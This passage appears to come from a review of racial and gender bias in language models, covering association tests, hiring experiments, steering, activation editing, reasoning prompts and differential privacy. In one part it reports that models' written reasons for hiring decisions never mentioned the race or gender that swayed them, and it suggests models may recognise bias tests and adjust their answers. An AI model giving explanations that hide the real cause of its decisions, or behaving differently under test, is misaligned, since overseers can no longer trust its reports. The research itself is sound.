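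race blindness = change in P("color") − change in P("race")

The score is an average over the model's layers. A positive score means the activations pushed the model towards colour, and a negative score means they pushed it towards race.

| Words in the pairing prompt | Tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| "Black" and "white", labelled as colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
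| Names such as DeShawn and Jake | −0.345 | −0.038 |

The tuned model gave the plain words almost exactly the same scores as words that the prompt had labelled as colours. Names produced a strong shift the other way, which shows that the model could still distinguish race. These results support the claim that it processed "black" as a colour.

The base model's results are harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues take its scores near zero to mean that it retained both meanings of "black". But its scores were also close to zero for names, which cannot be colours. Perhaps the base model simply responded less to the question about the masked word. In that case, the experiment would be good evidence of how the tuned model reads "black", but weak evidence of whether tuning changed that reading.

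### Making the model notice race

If missing the racial meaning of "black" and "white" causes the bias, restoring that meaning should reduce it. Sun and colleagues tested this with steering, which means changing a model's activations to alter its behaviour. They took activations for the two words from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the tuned 8-billion-parameter model while it worked on the pairing prompts. The average share of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, a little over half of the way to 50%.

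| Stereotype | Biased pairings before | Biased pairings after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasantness | 100% | 75% |
| Guilt | 100% | 82.5% |
| Weapons | 90% | 57.5% |

Steering worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18 of 32. This fits the idea that the model resolves the meaning of ambiguous words early.

The researchers also fine-tuned the same model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about black and white received an answer about race. Biased pairings fell to 42.4%, a slight lean in the opposite direction. Explicit bias also fell. When they changed only the early layers, the share of explicit prompts with biased answers dropped from 61.1% to 11.5%, and biased answers on BBQ's questions about black and white people dropped from 46.5% to 26.4%. When they changed later layers or all layers, the model failed to give a definite answer about 17%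 of the time, up from 0.7%.

The fine-tuning result is weaker evidence for the theory than the steering result. In one training answer, black and white employees experience workplace policies differently because of uneven enforcement and corporate bias. A model trained on sentences like this learns both that black can refer to a race and that racial discrimination is a problem, either of which could change its answers.

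The theory is meant to explain why a model that avoids explicit racism still shows implicit bias. The 70-billion-parameter model fits that description, with 8.1% explicit bias, but the researchers did the internal tests and the steering on a smaller model. Even after Meta had tuned it, the smaller model gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, so any safeguards it had were not working well when the prompt came close to naming the stereotype. The steering experiment shows that a racial reading changes the smaller model's answers, but the larger model may work differently.

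### Race or colour?

If the tuned model treats "black" as a colour, its answers may not be about black people. English has many phrases in which black is bad and white is good or harmless, such as "blackmail", "black market" and "white lie", and some of these have nothing to do with race. A model that pairs "black" with "guilty" could be reproducing this pattern.

The study's figures support the objection. When the prompts explicitly described the words as colours, the tuned 70-billion-parameter model gave the "biased" pairing 93.6% of the time, about as often as with the plain words. When the prompts used names that suggest a person's race, the figure was 38.5%, meaning the model more often paired the negative words with the white-sounding names.

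Sun and colleagues reply that they count an association as biased if a reader could plausibly take it to be racial, whatever produced it. This is a reasonable standard for text that the public will see, because a black reader who sees a chatbot pair "black" with "guilty" cannot know that "black" referred to paint.

A bare choice between "black" and "white" is a poor predictor of how a model will treat people, because an employer's software receives names, colleges and dialects, and very rarely a choice like that. On the test closest to those real conditions, the tuned model did not favour white people. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a safeguard can miss an ambiguous word, but it does not show that tuning made Llama 3 more prejudiced against black people.

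### Six stereotypes in six chat models

In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of stereotypes in six tuned models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the implicit test, they gave each model a sentence with two blanks, for example one linked to "good" and the other to "bad", and a shuffled list of ten words to fill them with, five for each group. In the race test, the words included names. In the explicit test, they showed the model the completed stereotype and asked how far it agreed.

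The researchers ran each test 200 times per model and counted the share of stereotypical answers. The lowest and highest scores among the six models were:

| Stereotype | Implicit test | Explicit test |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and occupations | 73–100% | 0–55% |
| Gender and career or family | 48–94% | 0–38% |
| Disability | 49–91% | 0–17% |
| Age | 45–86% | 0–7% |
| Gender, science and the arts | 43–79% | 0–14% |
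| Race | 27–46% | 0–1% |

The implicit scores should be compared with what chance would produce. A model that chose two of the ten words at random would produce the stereotype about 28% of the time (5/10 × 5/9). A model that always chose one word from each group, but assigned them at random, would produce it 50% of the time. Scores for gender and occupations are well above both figures in every model. Scores for race are between the two figures or close to the lower one, so they are not clear evidence of racial bias. This matches the result for names in Llama 3 and suggests that tuned models have stronger associations about gender than about race, at least on tests like these.

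The explicit scores for occupations are also higher than expected for an "explicitly unbiased" model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with 55% of these stereotypes. But the researchers used American labour statistics to choose jobs dominated by men or women, so a statement associating women with one job and men with another can be read as a fact about the workforce, and agreeing with it is not necessarily prejudice.

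Zhao and colleagues then tuned two small base models, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, using DPO, which trains directly on people's choices. The choices came from a public Anthropic dataset about harmless answers. They repeated both tests every 100 training steps. Explicit bias fell almost to zero, while implicit bias stayed within a narrow range. This tests tuning more cleanly than comparing two finished products does, because only the preference training changed.

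The results show implicit bias staying about the same after tuning in models far smaller than any leading chatbot, whereas it rose in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Scale had a clearer effect than tuning. Among untuned Llama models, larger ones trained on more text had less explicit bias and more implicit bias. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, scored 3% for explicit bias and about 72% for implicit bias.

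That 3% complicates the usual explanation, in which pretraining creates explicit bias and human feedback suppresses it. The tuned version of the same model agreed with an average of 21% of the stereotypes across the six categories. Some of the difference may arise because base and tuned models answer questionnaires differently, but the largest base model evidently rejected most stereotypes without human feedback.

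### Dialect bias through three kinds of tuning

Barnhart and colleagues asked whether a different tuning method would reduce covert bias more. They used Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers to tune the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3 with three methods. DPO and ORPO learn directly from preferences, while RLOO uses a reward model.

Before tuning, the model linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with mainstream English. None of the three methods changed this pattern much. Training for three times as long or using two other sets of preferences also made little difference. Mistral 7B started with a different pattern, which tuning also changed little. When the two sets of tweets did not match in meaning, almost every model linked less prestigious jobs with African American English.

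The figures for DPO show how a model can change without becoming less biased. The association between a trait and African American English rose by 0.175 on average, so the ratio of the two probabilities grew by about 19%. The standard deviation was only 0.031, so nearly all the traits moved by a similar amount in the same direction. "Brilliant" and "lazy" both became more likely after the dialect, and the model's associations with its speakers stayed much the same relative to one another.

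DPO shifted the bias even less when the researchers first trained the model on sample requests and answers, as developers normally do. The average shift was only 0.053. The researchers describe the bias as calcified, meaning that it had become harder to change. The first step could also have already moved the model closer to what the preference data rewards, leaving less for DPO to change.

The base model may have been trained on too little African American English to assess its speakers fairly, so Barnhart and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 to translate 74,806 of the preference examples into the dialect. Tuning on the translations moved the associations somewhat towards African American English but left the general pattern in place. The translations were synthetic, and they trained the model on which answers people prefer rather than on treating people who use the dialect equally.

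Meta's own tuned version, which had gone through far more training, came closest to treating good and bad traits alike in the tests with matched meanings, but it linked almost every trait with mainstream English. A developer who checked only whether good traits went with one dialect and bad traits with the other would have called this progress, although the dialect still affected nearly every answer.

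The experiments leave open whether human feedback can remove covert bias. Annotators judged harmlessness in general and were not asked to compare how a model treats two dialects. The reward models that developers use can also be biased towards mainstream English. Barnhart and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, using a method called LoRA that needs less computation, and acknowledge that full training might have changed the biases more. They also note that preferences about a prejudice are difficult to collect when no single answer reveals it.

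### Better ratings and lower pay

A model can also be biased in opposite directions on related questions. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven tuned models to act as hiring managers. They took 120 real, anonymous CVs from 24 industries and changed only the name, or added pronouns to a gender-neutral name. They asked separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay.

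Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely than men with the same CV to get the job. The models also tended to rate women as more qualified. Yet every model except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended lower pay for women on average. The models received each question separately, so they could not have lowered the salary to make up for a generous hiring decision.

With the basic prompt, the hiring results differed significantly by gender in only 5 of 13 combinations of model and name set. The widest pay gap, 11 cents on the dollar, came from Mistral's recommendations for consultants under one version of the prompt, but with all industries combined, the gap was under 3 cents, or less than $3,000 on a salary of $100,000. The models date from 2023 and early 2024.

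Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that the models may overcompensate when a question looks like a test of discrimination. This would fit with tuning that discourages obvious sexism. A single story about a female nurse or a single offer of $97,000 looks reasonable unless someone compares it with others. But the researchers did not test any base models, so they cannot say whether tuning caused either result.

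The two results could cancel out in an average, as some reward models' biases did. But a woman who gets the job still receives the lower offer, and her better chance of being hired does not make up for it.

### Do association tests predict decisions?

Most of the evidence that tuning leaves implicit bias in place comes from tests of word associations. These associations matter to the public mainly if they affect what a model does. Researchers based the tests on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words and faces into categories. People's scores on it predict discriminatory behaviour poorly. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Oswald and colleagues found an average correlation of only about 0.15.

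In the version for language models, the model pairs words instead of being timed, and it often has no option to say that a pairing makes no sense. The explicit questions allow it to disagree or stay neutral, so part of the gap between explicit and implicit bias may come from the form of the question. Even a person who rejects sexism could guess that there is an expected way to pair "Julia" and "Ben" with "wedding" and "office".

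This could also explain why more capable models often do worse. Zhao and colleagues found that models that users ranked higher tended to have higher implicit scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the top-ranked of the six, averaged 79%, and Llama 2, the lowest-ranked, averaged 50%. Better models may have absorbed more stereotypes, but they may also be better at recognising which pairing a test is designed to detect, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

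Bai and colleagues offer the best evidence that a model's word associations matter. In their study, these associations predicted the model's choices between two people better than an older measure based on word embeddings did. But the study shows only that associations can guide a decision when a model has almost no other information. Its decision test gave the model little beyond two invented people, whereas a hiring manager's prompt normally includes a CV. The test also drew on the same stereotypes as the association test.

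A model's stereotyped associations can fail to predict how it judges a CV. GPT-4 Turbo gave the stereotypical answer in 74% of the tests about gender and careers and 95% of those about gender and occupations. Yet in the hiring study, a version of GPT-4 Turbo did not favour men, and it was one of the two models that did not recommend lower pay for women. The two studies used different prompts, and tuning may have taught the model to be careful about hiring in particular.

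A good score on an association test would not guarantee fair decisions either. Tan and colleagues used anonymised CVs to test decisions directly, and Hofmann and colleagues used mock trials. Such tests can also be unrealistic, but they measure the gap in the decision itself, so a developer does not have to guess whether an association will affect decisions.

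## Can the remaining bias be corrected in a finished language model?

A company that finds bias in a finished classifier can set a separate threshold for each group. A chatbot usually answers in words, with no score to adjust, so researchers have tried other corrections. They instruct the model not to discriminate, have it reason before it answers, or change its internal activations while it runs. Some also train the finished model a little further.

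### Telling the model not to discriminate

The easiest correction is to add a sentence to the prompt. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues had a language model make decisions about invented people, such as whether to hire them or give them credit, and varied only details such as race and gender. Telling the model that these characteristics must not influence the decision worked well. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still work when a prompt more closely resembles one an employer would write.

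The researchers took 111 real CVs from information technology, changed the names and pronouns to suggest a black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias statements, ranging from a reminder of the law to a long passage on fair hiring. In this simple setup, the four open models showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points.

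The researchers then added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any test was 12 points averaged over the four statements, and 15 points with a single statement.

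The gaps consistently favoured black applicants over white ones and women over men, even though two of the statements explicitly ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups. Meta's description included a passage about valuing people from all backgrounds, but deleting it left gaps of similar size. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that models overcompensate when they recognise a test of discrimination. This fits the direction of the bias but does not easily explain why the gaps were smallest in the simple prompts, which look most like such a test.

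These prompts still left out information a real employer would include, above all a detailed job description. The study is therefore stronger evidence that anti-bias instructions are fragile than that employers' software favours black and female applicants by 12 points.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations that three commercial models gave in conditions with significant gaps, and also had GPT-4o review them. None mentioned race or gender. They also found 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason at length, changed its decision with the applicant's name, and again no explanation mentioned race or gender. In one case, the model accepted a black woman on the grounds that her skills from government IT work were transferable, but rejected a white man with the same CV, partly because he lacked experience at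 a modern technology company. Each explanation sounds reasonable, so an employer would notice the problem only by submitting the same CV under different names.

### Reasoning before answering

Asking a model to reason might reduce its bias, even if the reasoning doesn't reveal that bias. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before each decision removed the racial gap that Meta's description had caused. The gap returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

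In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran Bai and colleagues' word-pairing test 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means every pairing follows the stereotype.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
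| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the clearest, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The GPT row compares two different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Llama had no built-in reasoning mode, and the researchers told it to think step by step instead. That could explain why it did not improve, but Gemini had a built-in mode and barely improved.

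Apsel and Jones repeated the test with words unrelated to social groups to find out whether reasoning weakens all word associations. "Cause" is a neutral word that often appears near words for bad things, such as "damage" and "illness", while "restore" often appears near words for good things. Reasoning did not significantly change how the models paired these words. The researchers suggest that reasoning lets a model apply the values it learned in tuning, which cover racism and sexism but not the word "cause".

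The results for individual stereotypes fit this explanation. Reasoning reduced the association between race and guilt the most and barely changed associations with "dark" and "light" skin, perhaps because those words have many uses unrelated to people. But the models may only have detected a bias test and balanced their answers, in which case the improvement might not carry over to hiring.

Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They tested five open models on multiple-choice questions about gender, where the correct answer was always that the text did not say. They compared immediate answers with answers that followed the instruction "Let's think step by step". The shares of correct answers on BBQ and on SocioEconomicQA, a newer test of stereotypes about people's economic position, were:

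| Model | BBQ: immediate | BBQ: step by step | SocioEconomicQA: immediate | SocioEconomicQA: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 43% | 76% | 22% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 95% | 65% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97% | 93% |
| QwQ 32B | 97% | 99% | 85% | 68% |

Reasoning helped the two models that started with the most errors. The Qwen models had little room to improve on BBQ, and they got worse on the newer test. QwQ, a model trained to reason, lost 17 points.

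Pearman and colleagues suspect that some of the gains came from memorization. When reasoning about ambiguous BBQ questions, at least one model reproduced text from the longer versions, which contain the answer. Openly biased statements appeared only in reasoning about SocioEconomicQA, which the researchers say came out after all five models had finished training. That test also covers different stereotypes, so the models' unfamiliarity with it may not be the only reason for the biased statements.

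They also call the improvements superficial because bias remained detectable inside the models. They trained small classifiers to predict from the models' activations whether an answer would be stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or "unknown", and most of these classifiers were very accurate. This is weak evidence that the bias survived, since a model's activations have to contain information about its upcoming answer, whether or not that answer is biased.

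The two studies' results differ partly because they used different models and tests. Apsel and Jones mostly used large commercial models and a test that forces a choice, so even a modest shift in the pairings changes the score. Pearman and colleagues used smaller models and questions that let a model decline to choose, which the better ones already did almost every time. Longer reasoning gave those models more chances to switch from the right answer to a wrong one.

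### How reasoning can add bias

*Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (Luo, Maab and colleagues, 2025) compared three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary tuned models of the same size and family. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, where the text does not contain the answer, the reasoning model was less accurate in every pair. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 91.7%, compared with 98.7% for its counterpart. When the text did contain the answer, the reasoning models were more accurate, with scores of 95.4% and 89.7% in the same pair.

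One BBQ question describes a grandfather and granddaughter trying to book a taxi with an app, and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. A reasoning model may first write that the text doesn't give the answer, then bring up the idea that older people often struggle with technology, make up a detail to support it, and choose the grandfather. Three annotators read the reasoning behind 300 wrong answers and found that 85% repeated a stereotype as justification and 74% introduced irrelevant or invented information. The annotators agreed only moderately, so these percentages are rough.

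Reasoning length predicted errors poorly. Words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often mark a change of direction, predicted them better. Accuracy on ambiguous questions fell sharply when these words appeared three or more times.

Making the models answer immediately, without reasoning first, was even worse. Accuracy on ambiguous questions fell from 84.3% to 26.1% for one model and from 78.9% to 63.6% for another. But these models had been trained to reason before answering, so the drops do not show that reasoning would help a model trained without it.

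Luo and colleagues instead gave each model its own reasoning, defined the two mistakes, and told it to check for them. This raised accuracy on ambiguous questions to 91.0% and 87.0% and halved the measured bias. Accuracy on questions with a stated answer fell from 86.2% to 84.3% and from 90.5% to 89.1%.

Training a model to reason may also weaken what it learned in earlier tuning. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared reasoning models with the tuned models they were built from. Stereotyping increased most after reinforcement learning that rewarded good reasoning. Training on worked examples barely changed stereotyping under neutral prompts, but when a prompt encouraged bias without naming a group, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 1.8% to 6.9%.

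More recent commercial models have a related weakness. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, medical notes about patients with stigmatised conditions such as obesity and sickle cell disease. The neutral and stigmatising versions of the notes contained the same medical facts but worded them differently, for example writing that a patient "is insisting" he has 10/10 pain rather than that he "still has 10/10 pain". All nine models tended to recommend less intensive treatment after reading the stigmatising notes. Setting the models to reason more reduced this effect only partly. Having them first rewrite the notes in neutral language helped less, perhaps because they did not recognise all the wording that influenced them.

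### Editing the model's activations

Even with prompts and reasoning, the model can still use a person's race or sex. Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove that information while the model was running. Their method aims to make the model represent applicants of different races similarly, whereas Sun and colleagues had reduced bias in word pairings by making a model represent race more clearly.

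The method starts with Tamkin and colleagues' invented scenarios. At each layer of the model, the researchers averaged the activations for prompts about white people and for prompts about black people, then subtracted one average from the other. They divided each number in the result by how much it normally varies and scaled the list to length 1 to get a race direction, u. They found a gender direction the same way.

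If m₁ and m₂ are the two groups' average activations, the midpoint between them along u is

b = (m₁ · u + m₂ · u) / 2

As the model reads a CV, the method changes each activation v to

new v = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose the white average along the race direction is 12 and the black average is 8. The formula sets every activation's value along that direction to the midpoint, 10, and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The researchers applied this change for both race and gender, at every layer and every position in the text.

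The midpoint keeps activations closer to the model's normal range than zero does. In the example, zero is far from any value the model normally produces. Setting the value to zero would be simpler, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

After the edit, the gaps between groups were typically below 1 percentage point and never above 2.5, even with company descriptions and strict selection. The edit also worked when race could only be inferred from the CV. The models had favoured applicants who belonged to an alumni network of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically black, over those from Georgetown or Emory. The edit, which used directions learned from names in invented scenarios, greatly reduced this bias in real CVs.

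The cost varied between models. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and the share of applicants the models chose to interview when the prompt included realistic details:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interviewed before | Interviewed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
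| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the removal of bias, but that cannot fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. If two equally large groups have rates 12 points apart, raising the lower rate to match the higher one increases the overall rate by only 6 points. The edit therefore probably also made the model more lenient. An employer would have to check both how selective an edited model was and whether it treated groups equally.

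The experiment covered only black and white applicants and only men and women. Like LEACE, the edit acts on a chosen direction and may leave other traces of race or sex in the activations. It also requires access to the model's internals, so a company that uses GPT or Claude through the internet would need the developer to apply it.

One advantage is that the edit is reversible. Anthis and colleagues considered task-by-task control infeasible, but a developer could switch this edit on for screening CVs and off when a user wants help responding to a sexist remark. Karvonen and Marks did not test such a system.

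### When correcting one bias worsens another

A correction aimed at gender could also change how a model treats race or religion. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested this on ten models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. The researchers used four methods: an anti-bias prompt, two ways of removing a bias direction from the activations, and BiasEdit, which permanently changes some of the model's parameters. Each run targeted stereotypes about gender, race, religion or professions, and the researchers then measured all four kinds of stereotype.

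Their main score, from the StereoSet benchmark, combines bias with basic language ability:

score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

L is the percentage of items on which the model ranks a sensible continuation above an irrelevant one. S is the percentage on which it ranks the stereotype above its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases, and the score for the other biases became significantly worse in 31.5% of cases.

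The score can fall without bias increasing. If L is 90 and S is 60, the score is 72. If the correction damages the model's language ability and L falls to 80, the score drops to 64, even though the model prefers stereotypes as often as before. Some of the harm to other categories was therefore probably due to lost language ability. Language ability fell in seven of the ten models, and smaller models usually lost more.

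In many runs, however, the preference for stereotypes fell in the targeted category and rose in others. Chand and colleagues think models represent these categories in overlapping ways, because religion often appears alongside ethnicity and gender roles in training text. An edit to one category would then disturb the others. Religion showed the largest changes in both directions, but it had only 78 test items, so a few different answers could shift its score noticeably.

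The methods also often failed at their main task, reducing the model's preference for the targeted stereotypes. BiasEdit succeeded in 72.5% of runs, prompts in 45%, and the two activation methods in 42.5% and 35%. Changing the scores at random would reduce the preference about half the time.

Activation editing may have worked less well for Chand and colleagues than for Karvonen and Marks because the two studies edited and tested the models differently. Chand and colleagues found their directions from short phrases such as "He is" and "She is", changed at most the last five layers, and set the whole component to zero. Karvonen and Marks used full scenarios, changed every layer, and moved activations to the midpoint. They also measured yes-or-no decisions, while StereoSet compares the probabilities a model assigns to sentences. Prompts may have worked poorly because seven of the ten models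 were base models, which had not learned to follow instructions.

### Prompting or further training?

Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, compared four kinds of prompt with four kinds of training. One of their tests used BBQ's ambiguous questions, and they counted an answer as free of bias if it declined to choose or named the person who did not fit the stereotype. The results for three of the seven models were:

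| Correction | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 81.2% | 44.3% |
| Prompt: warn about bias | 52.6% | 91.6% | 46.7% |
| Prompt: review the first answer | 82.7% | 90.8% | 58.4% |
| Prompt: rewrite the question first | 95.5% | 92.1% | 80.7% |
| Prompt: reason to avoid bias | 82.8% | 92.6% | 87.2% |
| Training: unbiased examples | 52.1% | 81.2% | 44.4% |
| Training: DPO | 58.6% | 85.9% | 43.4% |
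| Training: Safe RLHF | 46.1% | 47.3% | 38.8% |
| Training: task vector | 82.8% | 90.0% | 64.6% |

Prompts did better on average, but a high score does not necessarily mean that a model is unbiased. The question named only the two people, and the model had to choose one. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so Llama's original 52.4% does not indicate a strong preference for stereotypes. A model that always chose against the stereotype would score 100%, even though it would also be guessing.

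The best prompt depended on the task. A simple warning barely helped Llama and Qwen on BBQ, but in long conversations it raised Qwen's score from 58.8% to 94.2%. Rewriting the question worked well on short BBQ items but less well in long conversations, where it sometimes changed the meaning of the request.

Asking a model to reason helped more consistently in Xu and colleagues' study than in Pearman and colleagues'. Xu and colleagues told the models to reason in order to avoid bias, whereas Pearman and colleagues asked them only to think step by step, which could explain much of the difference. The same instruction may not work for hiring, though. The stereotype in a BBQ question is easy to spot, and the model can decline to answer. A recruiter's prompt doesn't mention stereotypes and requires a decision.

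The training method that reduced bias the most also did the most damage to the model's other abilities. The researchers trained a copy of the model to give biased answers, measured how its internal numbers had changed, and subtracted that change, called a task vector, from the original model. Llama's score fell by 22.6 percentage points on a reading test and 34 on a test of cause and effect. The other training methods mostly changed these scores by no more than 3 points, but they also reduced bias less.

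DPO on examples about gender alone reduced other kinds of bias about as well as DPO on all the categories together. The spillover that Chand and colleagues found was harmful, perhaps because editing one direction or layer can disturb whatever else the model stores there, while DPO trains the model to avoid stereotypes in general.

### Large gains with no measured loss

Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) seem to avoid the trade-off between bias and ability in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*. They fine-tuned three small models on questions that invite prejudice, such as whether men or women are lazier. They started with 385 questions and rewrote each in six ways, for instance by swapping the order of the groups or adding "This is purely a hypothetical scenario". They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary factual questions.

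| Model | Unbiased answers, before | After | Ordinary questions correct, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.7% | 88.9% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.0% | 88.8% | 53.2% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 54.9% | 87.6% | 45.8% | 44.4% |

None of the losses on ordinary questions was statistically significant. Putting seven examples in the prompt was much less reliable than fine-tuning and lowered the share of unbiased answers for both Llama models.

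The training explains much of this success. Salimian and colleagues taught the models three stock replies, one for each form of question: "No", "I can't answer that" and "It's not fair to say that". The test questions were new but used the same three templates and the same six kinds of rewriting, so a model could do well by recognising the format and giving the matching reply. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned models on unbiased short stories with continuations but tested them on questions. The models had to apply what they had learned to a different task, and the fine-tuning achieved almost nothing.

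The study's definition of bias also favours refusals. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 answered one question about sexually transmitted diseases among Native Americans by citing poverty, poor access to healthcare and historical trauma. Salimian and colleagues count this answer as biased because the model accepted the question's premise. The model should correct a false premise, but if the premise is true, a public health worker would need the explanation.

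The ordinary questions could not reveal this kind of loss because they did not involve comparisons between protected groups. A typical question was about the pH of pure water. Detecting the loss would require factual questions about differences between groups, such as which groups have the highest rates of diabetes, and counting unnecessary refusals as errors.

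## Does differential privacy reduce bias or add to it?

Unlike the methods described so far, which developers use to reduce bias, differential privacy is meant to limit what anyone can work out about one person's record from a trained model. But it also changes how the model learns, and most experiments have found that it lowers accuracy more for some groups than for others.

### What the guarantee promises

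Suppose a lender trains a model on 2,000 applicants' records, including Maria's, and then trains it again without hers. Under differential privacy, both runs must have a similar chance of producing any given model, so someone who sees the result cannot tell with much confidence whether Maria's record was there. The training procedure therefore has to include some randomness. If M is the procedure, D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one person's record, and S is any set of possible results, the guarantee is

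P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. Each computation on the data uses some of the budget, and the developer has to stop when it runs out. The number δ is a small allowance for failure, which developers usually set below one divided by the number of records. Researchers call the guarantee pure when δ is zero and approximate when it is not.

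Suppose that without Maria's record, training has a 1% chance of producing a model that refuses her. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, adding her record can raise that chance to at most 2.7% or lower it to no less than 0.37%. If ε is 5, the factor e^ε is 148, and the chance could in principle rise to 99%. Many of the experiments below use ε values between 2 and 10, where the formal guarantee is fairly weak.

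### Why people group it with debiasing

Differential privacy limits the influence of any one record on a model, which is partly why some lists of debiasing methods include it. It can keep a model from memorising one prejudiced loan officer's decision about one applicant, but it does little about bias in general, which usually comes from patterns that many records share. If thousands of sentences link nurses with women, removing any one of them barely changes the pattern, so a private model can still learn it.

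There is also a mathematical resemblance to individual fairness, the idea from *Fairness Through Awareness* that a model should treat similar people similarly. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of how fairness, privacy and interpretability affect one another, describe it as a Lipschitz condition, which means that a small change in the input can cause only a limited change in the output:

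difference between two people's outcomes ≤ L × difference between the two people

Here L is a constant. Pure differential privacy has the same form:

|ln P(M(D) ∈ S) − ln P(M(D′) ∈ S)| ≤ ε × number of records in which D and D′ differ

But individual fairness compares two people, while differential privacy compares two datasets. A lender that ignored past records, approved everyone in group A and refused everyone in group B would have perfect privacy (ε = 0), because no record could affect the result. Individual fairness doesn't guarantee groups equal approval rates either. If the lender measures similarity by income and group B earns less, it can treat people with similar incomes alike and still approve far fewer people from group B.

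### How DP-SGD trains a model

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which processes the data in small batches. Each example in a batch produces a gradient, which indicates how the model's internal numbers should change to reduce the error on that example. The gradient's length, or norm, reflects how large a change the example calls for. DP-SGD adds privacy to this procedure:

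1. Draw a random batch of examples.
2. Compute each example's gradient separately.
3. Clip every gradient whose norm exceeds a limit C, by multiplying it by C / norm.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise with a standard deviation of z × C to every number in the total.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the model.
6. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and repeat until the model is trained or the budget runs out.

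Clipping caps what one person can contribute to a step, and the noise hides contributions of that size.

Both changes can hurt a small group. Suppose a batch contains 95 majority examples, each with a gradient norm of 1, and five minority examples, each with a norm of 10. The minority's gradients are larger because the model has seen few such examples and still gets them wrong. The minority accounts for 50 of the summed norm of 145, or 34%. Clipping at 1 leaves the majority's gradients unchanged but cuts each minority gradient to a norm of 1, which reduces the minority's share to 5%.

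Clipping can also change the direction of the model's update. If all the majority's gradients point one way and all the minority's point at right angles to them, the combined update before clipping points 28 degrees away from the majority's direction. After clipping, it points only 3 degrees away, so the model learns almost entirely from the majority.

The algorithm then adds noise. With z at 0.8 and C at 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 in any direction, which is less than 1% of the majority's combined gradient of 95 but 16% of the minority's 5. The noise has to be large enough to hide any one person's contribution, whichever group they belong to, so it does not shrink for a group with few members.

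Simple statistics have the same problem. An agency that publishes a count with an ε of 0.1 typically has to change it by about 10. This hardly matters in a school district with 10,000 poor children, but it could make a district with 20 appear to have 10 or 30. The error can also favour small groups. Ferry and colleagues describe a study of school funding based on noisy census data, in which small districts often received too much. One cause of such errors is that agencies change negative counts to zero, which raises small counts on average.

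### Faces, tweets and handwritten digits

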